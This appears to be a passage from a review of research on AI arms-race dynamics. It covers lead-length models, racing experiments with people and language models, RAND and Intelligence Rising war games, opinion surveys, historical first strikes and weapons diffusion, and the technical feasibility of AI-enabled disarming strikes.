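Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models self-improvement and copying separately, whereas Sytsma combines them in λ₁. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less left to copy as it drew closer. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan chose the model's values to match a scenario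 in which the follower catches up in 12 months, so the 81 percent is not a measurement. The example still shows that a six-month lead can take very different amounts of time to close, depending on whether the follower can do the remaining research itself.

### Accidents, politics and trade

Sytsma assumes that AGI reliably does what its operators want. That assumption matters more for a lasting lead than for a brief one, because a leader that needs ten years to build a hundredfold advantage has to avoid disaster for ten years. If the risk were 5 percent a year, to pick a number for illustration, the chance of a disaster in that time would be about 40 percent. A smaller accident might also lead the government to restrict the technology before the gap had grown much.

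Political opposition can slow the leader even without an accident. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the United States, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Sytsma's model leaves out political opposition and assumes that extra income leads to extra hardware at a constant rate.

The follower in the model also has no allies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains why allies could be decisive. If larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, an early lead in size keeps increasing. But countries that trade with each other grow like one large economy, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest if the others formed a bloc. It would first need more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter today, and Forethought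 considers it plausible that AI could raise its share above half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

To keep its lead, even a country with more than half of world output would have to stop others from copying its technology. Forethought doubts that a leading country would do this by default. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by helping foreign firms build robots and other new machines, and each would fear losing those customers to a competitor. To stay ahead, the American government would have to block many of these sales and accept lower growth at home. The economic motive that makes companies hurry to develop AI would therefore also make them spread it, and a lasting national lead would probably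 depend on a government that valued the lead more than growth.

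## Experiments and war games on racing behaviour

Models of the AI race describe what rivals would do if they calculated correctly. Researchers have also put volunteers, policymakers and language models into simplified races to see what they do in practice.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

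Players also earned a few points in every round:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earned a player more in each round whatever the rival did, but a winner who had chosen it could lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The same kind of risk applied to tied players but not to losers.

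### How people responded to the risk

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected players to be more careful under the 90 percent maximum than under the 60 percent one, and players' general taste for risk to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both maximums, and the gamble they had picked in an earlier task did not predict their choices in the race.

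The payoffs may explain why the level of risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and collects 110.4 points, while the rival gets 8.6. The winner's chance of losing those points is 6.7 percent under the 60 percent maximum and 10 percent under the 90 percent maximum. A player who chooses Unsafe once therefore earns about 103 points on average in the first case and 99 in the second, both far more than the 59 from a tie.

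Fernández Domingos and Han later added the group with a 10 percent maximum, whose members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that a low enough risk makes people less careful. The difference was not significant in the regressions, which adjusted for earlier moves and the players' backgrounds. The researchers also recruited the three groups at different times, and 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

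### Copying a rival and catching up

Fernández Domingos and Han found nothing in their planned comparisons, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. In one regression, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

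The researchers had planned in advance to use a type of regression that allows for lasting differences between pairs. In that regression, the association was less than half as strong as in the comparable one and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Copying may still explain the result, because the researchers matched partners at random, so any lasting resemblance between them could have come from copying in the early rounds.

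The evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is less convincing than the paper's title suggests. Among players who, like their rivals, had chosen Safe in the previous round, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This association was barely significant when the regression included each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, that those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of position is hard to isolate, partly because Unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many of the most reckless players.

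Fernández Domingos and Han attribute these patterns to fear of falling behind, but players may instead have been calculating how to win. Someone half a step behind will lose the whole prize unless they catch up, and the only way to gain on a rival who keeps choosing Safe is to choose Unsafe. A game with a smaller prize for a narrow win could help distinguish the two explanations, since a calculating player would have less reason to choose Unsafe when slightly behind.

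The experiment also had no comparison group of people who developed the technology alone, so it cannot show that competition itself made anyone less careful.

The risk in the experiment was private, unlike the shared risk in most models of the AI race. A reckless winner could lose only their own earnings, without endangering a careful loser. People might take more risk if others bore part of it, or they might take less to avoid harming a stranger. The stakes were also tiny. How someone treats the risk of losing £2 is a poor guide to how they would treat a danger to their company or country, and none of the players had to answer to a board, an electorate or a regulator.

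### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each play the same game against a copy of itself. Both researchers who ran the human experiment also worked on the study. The paper's full title includes the word "frontier", but most of the seven are small models designed to be cheap to run.

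Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano.

Some AI models responded to the level of risk much more than people did. The table shows how often AI models and people chose Unsafe across whole races (for people, from the second round on). The last row is a prediction from a theoretical model in which players imitate whichever simple strategies earn the most.

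| | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Predicted by imitation model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closest to an abrupt switch, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano looks most like people here, but only on average. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, with 48 percent of the predictive weight in the researchers' statistical model, compared with only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. For Claude Sonnet 5 the weight was about the same as for people (51 percent), though it chose Unsafe far less often than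 they did.

People also varied much more than GPT-5-nano in how they played. Pham and colleagues sorted the early rounds into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

The models' behavior also changed greatly with a short instruction that described each company's executive at one of six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among the human players, measured risk tolerance had almost no connection with how they played. Anyone using language models to stand in for rival leaders could therefore get a reckless or a careful race by changing the model or a sentence of its instructions.

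It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoffs only 17 percent of the time. Its choices also depended on arbitrary labels. Retelling the game as a different story changed its behavior by up to 34 points when the letter P stood for Safe and Q for Unsafe, but made no difference when the letters swapped meanings.

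### More than two players

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rose steadily, so the results give little support to the idea that each extra competitor makes a race more reckless. They don't refute it either, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

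In the larger races, a player's position can be misleading evidence of how it reacts to being ahead or behind. Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the researchers told it to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because, once the model plays Unsafe often, the copies that do so most become the leaders, rather than because of how the model reacts to being ahead.

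### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

War games use more realistic situations and more experienced players, but they lack most of this control. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots. The exercise belongs to a series in which, according to RAND, players act as senior members of the American National Security Council and agree on advice for the president. A facilitator plays the national security advisor.

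Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play in total, which implies about 13 players a session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

In the first turn of Two Moonshots, players learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company told the government that it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI, and asked for support. The players had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timetable and the American claim.

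The players then argued about what China would gain by reaching AGI first. According to Predd and colleagues, players' answers shaped how much danger they would accept. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an important advantage favored a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. These beliefs also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely. Players who worried more about safety than about falling behind were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

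The players sensibly wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether an AGI lead would last, because in the scenario they had to choose a policy before they knew. Their disagreement fits the formal models, in which the choice to race depends on the value of winning and the size of the shared danger. The exercise also shows that experienced people given the same briefing can disagree about both.

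RAND's six sessions do not establish that belief in a first-mover advantage causes aggressive advice. Players who already favored confronting China might have found the advantage easier to believe in. RAND could test this by telling randomly chosen groups that experts expect the lead to last ten years, and telling the rest that experts expect six months. It would need many more sessions, since players in the same room influence each other.

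### Races in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game about possible futures for AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They report that races between teams were destabilizing, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.

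TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The attempt to stay ahead had given the rival a reason to attack, much as in the models of preventive war.

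The players' choice is evidence about how such people might act, but the moderator decided what the export ban would lead to, so the increased danger to Taiwan reflects the moderator's beliefs about China. The broader finding about destabilizing races has the same problem, because the people who ran the games also drew the lessons from them.

None of these methods can estimate how often real governments or companies would race, because the number of players who race depends largely on the scenario. Fernández Domingos and Han told every volunteer that they were in a race, and RAND wrote a Chinese crash program into the first turn. A real government might never start such a program, or might not learn of a rival's program until much later. The experiments with volunteers are useful for testing whether a particular change in the rules alters behavior, and the war games are useful for finding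 out which considerations policymakers raise.

### Public support for matching a rival

Researchers can ask far more people about matching a rival in a survey than in a war game. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which 39 percent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. If other countries developed these weapons first, 53 percent would support doing so and 32 percent would oppose it. But the question about other countries gave people a reason to say yes and didn't mention any reason to hold back.

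*AI on the Battlefield?* reports a more direct test with 2,500 Americans, who were more likely to support lethal autonomous weapons after learning that rivals or allies were already developing them. The paper concludes that concern for security can overcome opposition to such weapons. This is less certain because allies' programs also raised support, and an ally's weapons are hardly a threat. People may also take an ally's program as a sign that the weapons are acceptable or effective.

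In the same study, competition from other countries did not change support for international limits on AI in war. People can therefore want to match a rival and also want both sides to stop, as someone facing a prisoner's dilemma would.

Public support for using autonomous weapons seems to depend less on who the enemy is than on whether it has them. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support did not differ significantly depending on whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries.

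The public also distinguishes between developing a weapon and deploying it. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults in which 49 percent supported researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21 percent favored deployment. A government could therefore have public support for keeping up with a rival's research but still face opposition if it deployed the weapons.

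All these answers depend on what people hear first. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were less opposed to autonomous weapons after reading a scenario. Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016) objected that this was an unsurprising effect of priming and did not show that the public was less opposed than previously thought. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure settled opinion, but a survey meant to predict what the public would accept in a crisis needs the scenario, because a government that wanted autonomous weapons would certainly mention the enemy's weapons.

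### What security professionals say they would accept

People who advise on whether to race may answer differently from the public, which does not make that decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, reports its own survey in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council among the respondents. They answered between April 30 and July 15, 2026.

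Sixty-one percent of survey respondents put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the level at which they would stop pushing for American leadership in AI. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people. Forty percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, supported the survey.

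This result is striking because people in this profession have strong reasons to value a lead over China, but it doesn't predict what they would recommend. A respondent could think the danger too high and still advise the president to keep going, believing that China would create the same danger anyway. IST could find out how many would do so by asking each respondent for two thresholds, one assuming that China also stops and one assuming that it doesn't.

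## The historical record of first strikes and new weapons

In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found that only three were preemptive, meaning that they broke out mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack it soon. An essay from the Carnegie Council lists the three as the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967.

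Reiter's explanation was mainly political. A state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies it needs, so its leaders often accept the military disadvantage of waiting. On October 6, 1973, for example, Israel's leaders knew that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours, but they decided against an air strike, largely because they feared losing American support. The Carnegie essay gives another reason, that rivals can rarely be sure whether each other's preparations for war are aggressive or defensive. If so, better surveillance could make preemption more common by removing that doubt, though it would also prevent some attacks based on false alarms.

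Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimated a much larger number: 29 percent of 79 wars between 1816 and 1997, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. He used databases that classify states as either satisfied with the existing order or trying to change it, rather than judging the motives in each war. He assumed that a satisfied state that attacks a dissatisfied one does so out of fear. This method can overcount or undercount, since a satisfied state may have other reasons to attack and a dissatisfied one may also be afraid. But Lindley found that satisfied attackers had less than half the power of their targets, while dissatisfied attackers had at least twice the power of theirs. This gives his assumption some support, because a state that attacks a much stronger one has probably concluded that waiting would be worse.

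Lindley's databases do not distinguish preemptive from preventive wars, so his count and Reiter's could both be right if most of the 23 wars were preventive. Two of Reiter's three cases are open to dispute. China joined a war that had already begun, and German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army and railways as well as about an immediate attack. Without those two cases, Reiter's count falls to one preemptive war in more than 160 years.

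A first-to-attack advantage can be dangerous even if preemptive wars are rare. Reiter measured the share of wars that were preemptive, but the danger depends on the share of crises that end in war. If only ten crises had offered a large advantage from striking first and three of them had led to preemptive war, preemptive wars would be rare but such crises would be very dangerous. His definition also excludes wars in which the advantage contributed but was not the main cause, which is the role Fearon's bargaining model suggests it would have. The record is good evidence that fear of attack seldom starts a war by itself, but it is weaker evidence about weapons that could disarm an enemy within minutes, because no state had them for most of the period.

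### Attacks on weapons programs

States have attacked their rivals' weapons programs more often. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars that had begun for other reasons, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway and Iraq's bombing of an Iranian power plant in the 1980s. Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 came without warning and outside any war.

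Several governments came close to attacking but held back. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration considered destroying China's nuclear facilities, possibly with tactical nuclear weapons. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. Potential attackers worried that they would fail, start a larger war or face international condemnation.

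According to Fuhrmann, attacks on nuclear facilities are most likely when the two states have fought before and the target is authoritarian. Every non-nuclear state whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic. Discussions of AI sabotage usually cast the United States, a nuclear-armed democracy, as the target. The nearest precedent is from 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and all of them missed.

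Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, concludes that limited attacks on weapons programs have generally failed to delay them. After Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor, which supporters of such attacks often cite, Saddam Hussein increased the nuclear program's staff and funding more than fifteenfold and moved it to secret sites. Iraqi scientists later said that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and French technicians and international inspectors had been watching it. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. Most hit their targets, but the coalition did not know where most of the program was.

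Israel's 2007 raid on Syria's reactor, which took place after Reiter's study, is a better example of success. It heavily damaged the reactor, and Syria bulldozed the remains instead of rebuilding. Fuhrmann argues that much of what makes a target easy or hard is the number of sites. Syria depended on one reactor, whereas Iran had at least six facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy. (His survey predates the Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.) An attacker could easily find an AI developer's largest data centers, but the developer's researchers and algorithms might survive the destruction of those centers. The attack could also persuade a government to spend more on its program and hide it better, as happened in Iraq.

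### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and had one of the clearest first-to-develop advantages in military history until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on August 29, 1949. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which surrendered within days, although historians disagree about how much the surrender was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet declaration of war. After the war, its monopoly on the bomb made it easier for the United States to send most of its soldiers home while promising to defend Western Europe against a much larger Soviet army.

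The American atomic monopoly did not give the United States control over Soviet policy. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe, rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin from June 1948. In response, the United States sent B-29s to Britain. This was the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade ended in May 1949, after Western aircraft had supplied the city for almost a year. The bomb may have deterred Stalin from shooting down those aircraft or acting more aggressively elsewhere. Nobody can measure that effect, because he would have shown the same restraint if he had never wanted to attack.

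The results were limited partly because the United States had few bombs. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It kept them in pieces, and a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 an American military committee assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. The United States was four years ahead in development, but it spent most of that time building enough weapons and bombers to take advantage of its lead.

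This also helps explain why the United States did not fight a preventive war while it still had a nuclear monopoly. Such a war would have been long, and Western Europe would probably have fallen early in it. Many Americans also thought it wrong to start a war, and the country had just finished fighting one. A few people argued for attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but the government never seriously considered it. The calls for a preventive strike that Fuhrmann mentions came in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons.

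Washington also misjudged how long its lead would last. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, while many of the project's scientists expected three to five. Reiter reports that in July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still expected no Soviet bomb until mid-1951. The Soviet Union tested one a few weeks later. The mistake probably made preventive war less likely, because a government that thinks it has years left can postpone the decision. Overestimating a rival's progress might increase the pressure to act.

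### HMS *Dreadnought*

The atomic bomb added to existing American military strength, but a new weapon can also destroy the value of its inventor's existing forces. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns instead of the usual four and steam turbines that made it faster than any earlier battleship. It made all older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Germany, which had been far behind, could now concentrate on matching the new ships, and it began building its own in 1907.

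Suppose, using invented numbers, that Britain had 40 old battleships and Germany had 20. If the old ships become worthless and Britain builds eight new ones while Germany builds five, Britain's lead falls from 20 ships to 3. Going first might therefore seem to have been a mistake for Britain.

Japan and the United States were already planning battleships armed mainly with heavy guns when Britain built *Dreadnought*. If Britain had waited, its older ships would still have become obsolete, and a rival would have had the first modern battleship. Britain finished *Dreadnought* in little more than a year and could build ships faster than Germany, so it still had the larger fleet in 1914. Going first was probably better for Britain than waiting, but worse than if no country had built such ships.

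The United States could face the same choice over AI. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* suggests that large numbers of cheap, networked weapons could make expensive ships and aircraft vulnerable. The country with the best ships and aircraft would lose most, but refusing to develop the new weapons would protect them only if its rivals refused too.

### Who can adopt a new weapon

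How long a first mover keeps its advantage depends on how easily others can follow. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) explains this with his adoption capacity theory. A state adopting a new way of fighting has to pay for it and reorganize its armed forces around it. The cost depends on the hardware and on whether the technology also has commercial uses. Reorganization is hardest when it changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

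| | Little reorganization | Much reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads quickly, so the lead is short | Flexible newcomers may overtake established powers |
| **High cost** | Other rich states can follow | Few states follow, so the lead may last for decades |

Aircraft carriers have spread slowly because they are expensive and hard to use. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and in 2018 China was only beginning to become competent at it after two decades of work. Railways spread much faster because businesses wanted them for moving goods. By the middle of the nineteenth century, armies across Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. Prussia was the first to combine them to move large forces quickly, but other armies reorganized and caught up.

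CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives an example of a longer lead. Late in the Cold War, the United States developed stealth aircraft and satellite-guided weapons to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, and other countries took decades to match its resulting ability to strike at long range. The French invented exploding shells in the nineteenth century but gained no comparable lead, because Britain and others adopted the shells faster and used them better.

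An established power may also fail to use its own inventions. The US Navy had a prototype drone, the X-47B, that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. The Navy chose a drone that refuels piloted aircraft instead of developing the X-47B into an armed drone. Horowitz thought this might be an early sign of the United States falling behind. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze drone video, met less resistance because it did not threaten any powerful group's role.

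This part of the theory is difficult to test in advance. Analysts can estimate the price of a ship, but they may not know whether a navy can reorganize until it tries. Horowitz acknowledges that arguments about organizational culture risk circular reasoning, since it is easy to call an organization flexible after it has succeeded.

### How the theory applies to AI

AI costs much more to invent than to copy. Training an advanced system takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes much less. Horowitz expected that if military AI came mostly from commercial research and therefore spread quickly, many countries would compete, and the competition would resemble the rivalry over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century more than the two-country race to the moon.

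Systems made only for military use would be harder to imitate. Software that coordinates a whole battle, for example, might depend on secret information and on links to other weapons. Even image recognition needs extra protection in war, because an enemy will try to hack or deceive it. Horowitz did not say which possibility was more likely. Companies have since built general models that armed forces can adapt. Leads in these models may therefore be short (the section after next gives current estimates), while leads in the military systems built around them may last longer.

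Horowitz expected states to hurry whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. They would fear falling behind a rival they cannot easily imitate if it spreads slowly, and feel they had to keep advancing just to keep up if it spreads quickly. This is plausible, but the pressure need not be equally strong in both cases. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the incentive to hurry shrinks as the second developer's payoff approaches the first's, so quick copying should reduce it. Horowitz's argument is most convincing if governments cannot tell how fast the technology is spreading, because they may then assume the worst.

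### Invention and diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that national power has depended less on inventing important technologies than on spreading them through the economy. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and work well with other inventions. These technologies take decades to raise productivity, so the country that invents one may not benefit most.

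Ding compares three industrial revolutions. Britain gained most from the first because machines spread through many industries, helped by institutes that taught mechanics in the evenings. In the second, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely in the United States, which Japan never overtook. Ding thinks the winners had broader training in ordinary engineering, though their rivals sometimes had more brilliant inventors.

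In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate Ding's book with him. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general. Ding replies that patents give some early indication. One method counts the fields of technology whose patents use a given technology's vocabulary. The objection is also weaker for AI than for most inventions, because AI already has uses in a very wide range of industries.

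David Kang, another contributor, thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States mainly because it had far fewer people. Ding answers that Japan's challenge was real because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent. But he also puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and at 85 percent of American output per person, that would give a total of about 43 percent. His two figures must therefore come from different ways of comparing prices. On the measure that gives 85 percent, Kang's point about size is stronger than Ding allows. The theory has so few cases that losing Japan as clear support would weaken it considerably.

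Britain was both an early inventor and the most successful user of industrial machines. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen note that countries with early monopolies may also be better at spreading technology. CNAS attributes Britain's lead, which took its rivals decades to close, to moving first, while Ding attributes it to diffusion. The British case is consistent with both explanations, so choosing between them depends mostly on the American and Japanese cases.

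### The diffusion marathon

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding applies his theory to current policy. He thinks American national security officials are preparing for a sprint in which the first country to develop AGI wins within a few years. He expects an "AI diffusion marathon" instead, lasting decades with no obvious finish line. In a marathon, a few months' lead in the best models would matter less than the number of businesses and public agencies that use AI well. In his response to reviewers, Ding also criticizes Washington's preoccupation with stopping advanced technology from leaking to China. In his view, turning away Chinese students would harm the United States by reducing its supply of AI engineers.

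Analysts who see the AI race as a marathon, in which deployment matters most, still disagree about who is ahead. In his book, Ding judged the United States better placed because it has a broader base of software engineers and its businesses have adopted more digital technology. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead, citing the use of AI in Chinese factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding looks mainly at the ability to adopt AI and the Stimson Center at visible adoption, so both could be right about what they measure. To say who is winning, governments would need to know which of these better predicts productivity.

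A long race also makes caution more valuable. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, proposes judging countries by their gains from AI minus their losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains 10 a year from AI but loses 30 in an accident every five years, while a more careful one gains 7 a year and avoids the accidents. After ten years the hasty country has 40 and the careful one 70. But if a decisive prize went to whichever country was ahead after one year, the hasty country would win it before its first accident. The case for resilience as a competitive strategy therefore depends partly on the race being long.

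### What carries over to AI

Historical examples tend to exaggerate the value of going first, because historians mostly remember new weapons that worked. In 1944, Germany became the first country to use a long-range ballistic missile, the V-2. The missile gained Germany little, and after the war the United States and the Soviet Union took its engineers and designs. A list of famous weapons would probably include the atomic bomb and leave out many projects that used up money without changing a war. A government choosing an AI project today cannot know whether it will turn out like the atomic bomb or like the projects left off the list.

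Stolen software could also end a lead much faster than stolen plans for a physical weapon. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to obtain uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. A thief who copied a finished AI model would need only computers to run it. The developer might keep an advantage if it had many more computers, or if it had already built the model into its industry and weapons.

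Self-improvement could instead lengthen a lead. It has partial precedents in the use of machine tools to make better machine tools and computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the work, and sales and emigration spread the results. Britain restricted exports of industrial machinery until 1843, but workers who moved abroad took their knowledge with them. If AI did most of its own research inside one laboratory, rivals would have fewer people to hire away and less equipment to copy. There is no historical example of this, so the historical record cannot rule out the self-improving lead in Sytsma's simulations. Horowitz doubted that any country would get far enough ahead in AGI to consolidate its lead before others caught up, but AGI was outside the scope of his article.

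AI might also shorten the long delay between invention and widespread use, which Ding's theory depends on. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. A company that lacked engineers could then use AI to install and maintain its AI systems, so broad technical education would matter less. The developer's head start would matter more, because the developer could turn a new capability into economic output before its rivals had that capability. The delay would shrink least where adoption required building a factory or changing a promotion system that military leaders wanted to keep.

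## Technical assessments of AI-enabled first strikes

No state has tried to destroy a rival's whole nuclear arsenal in a single attack, so analysts cannot use past cases to determine whether AI would make such an attack succeed. They have to work out what an attacker would need to do and which steps AI could make easier. The evidence about cyberattacks and drones is more direct, although people flew most of the drones in recent wars by remote control.

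### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

A disarming first strike has to defeat the victim's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) writes that the attacker must prevent the victim from launching its missiles on warning, before the attacker's warheads land. The attacker must also destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, shoot down any missiles that survive, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale believes these tasks are physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s.

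A state with such cheap hardware could search the oceans with satellites and underwater drones, and keep tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the rival can no longer restore its deterrent by building more missiles. This depends on a lead in AI, because if both states had the same AI, missiles would become cheaper too and the ratio might hardly change.

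Pimpale's own figures imply a smaller saving. At two American launch companies, research and development took 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales took another 21 to 22 percent. Even if AI did all of this work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, so hardware would become two or three times cheaper. For hardware to become ten times cheaper, manufacturing costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale expects parts to get cheaper because much of their price also pays for engineering work, but materials, fuel and test launches would still cost money.

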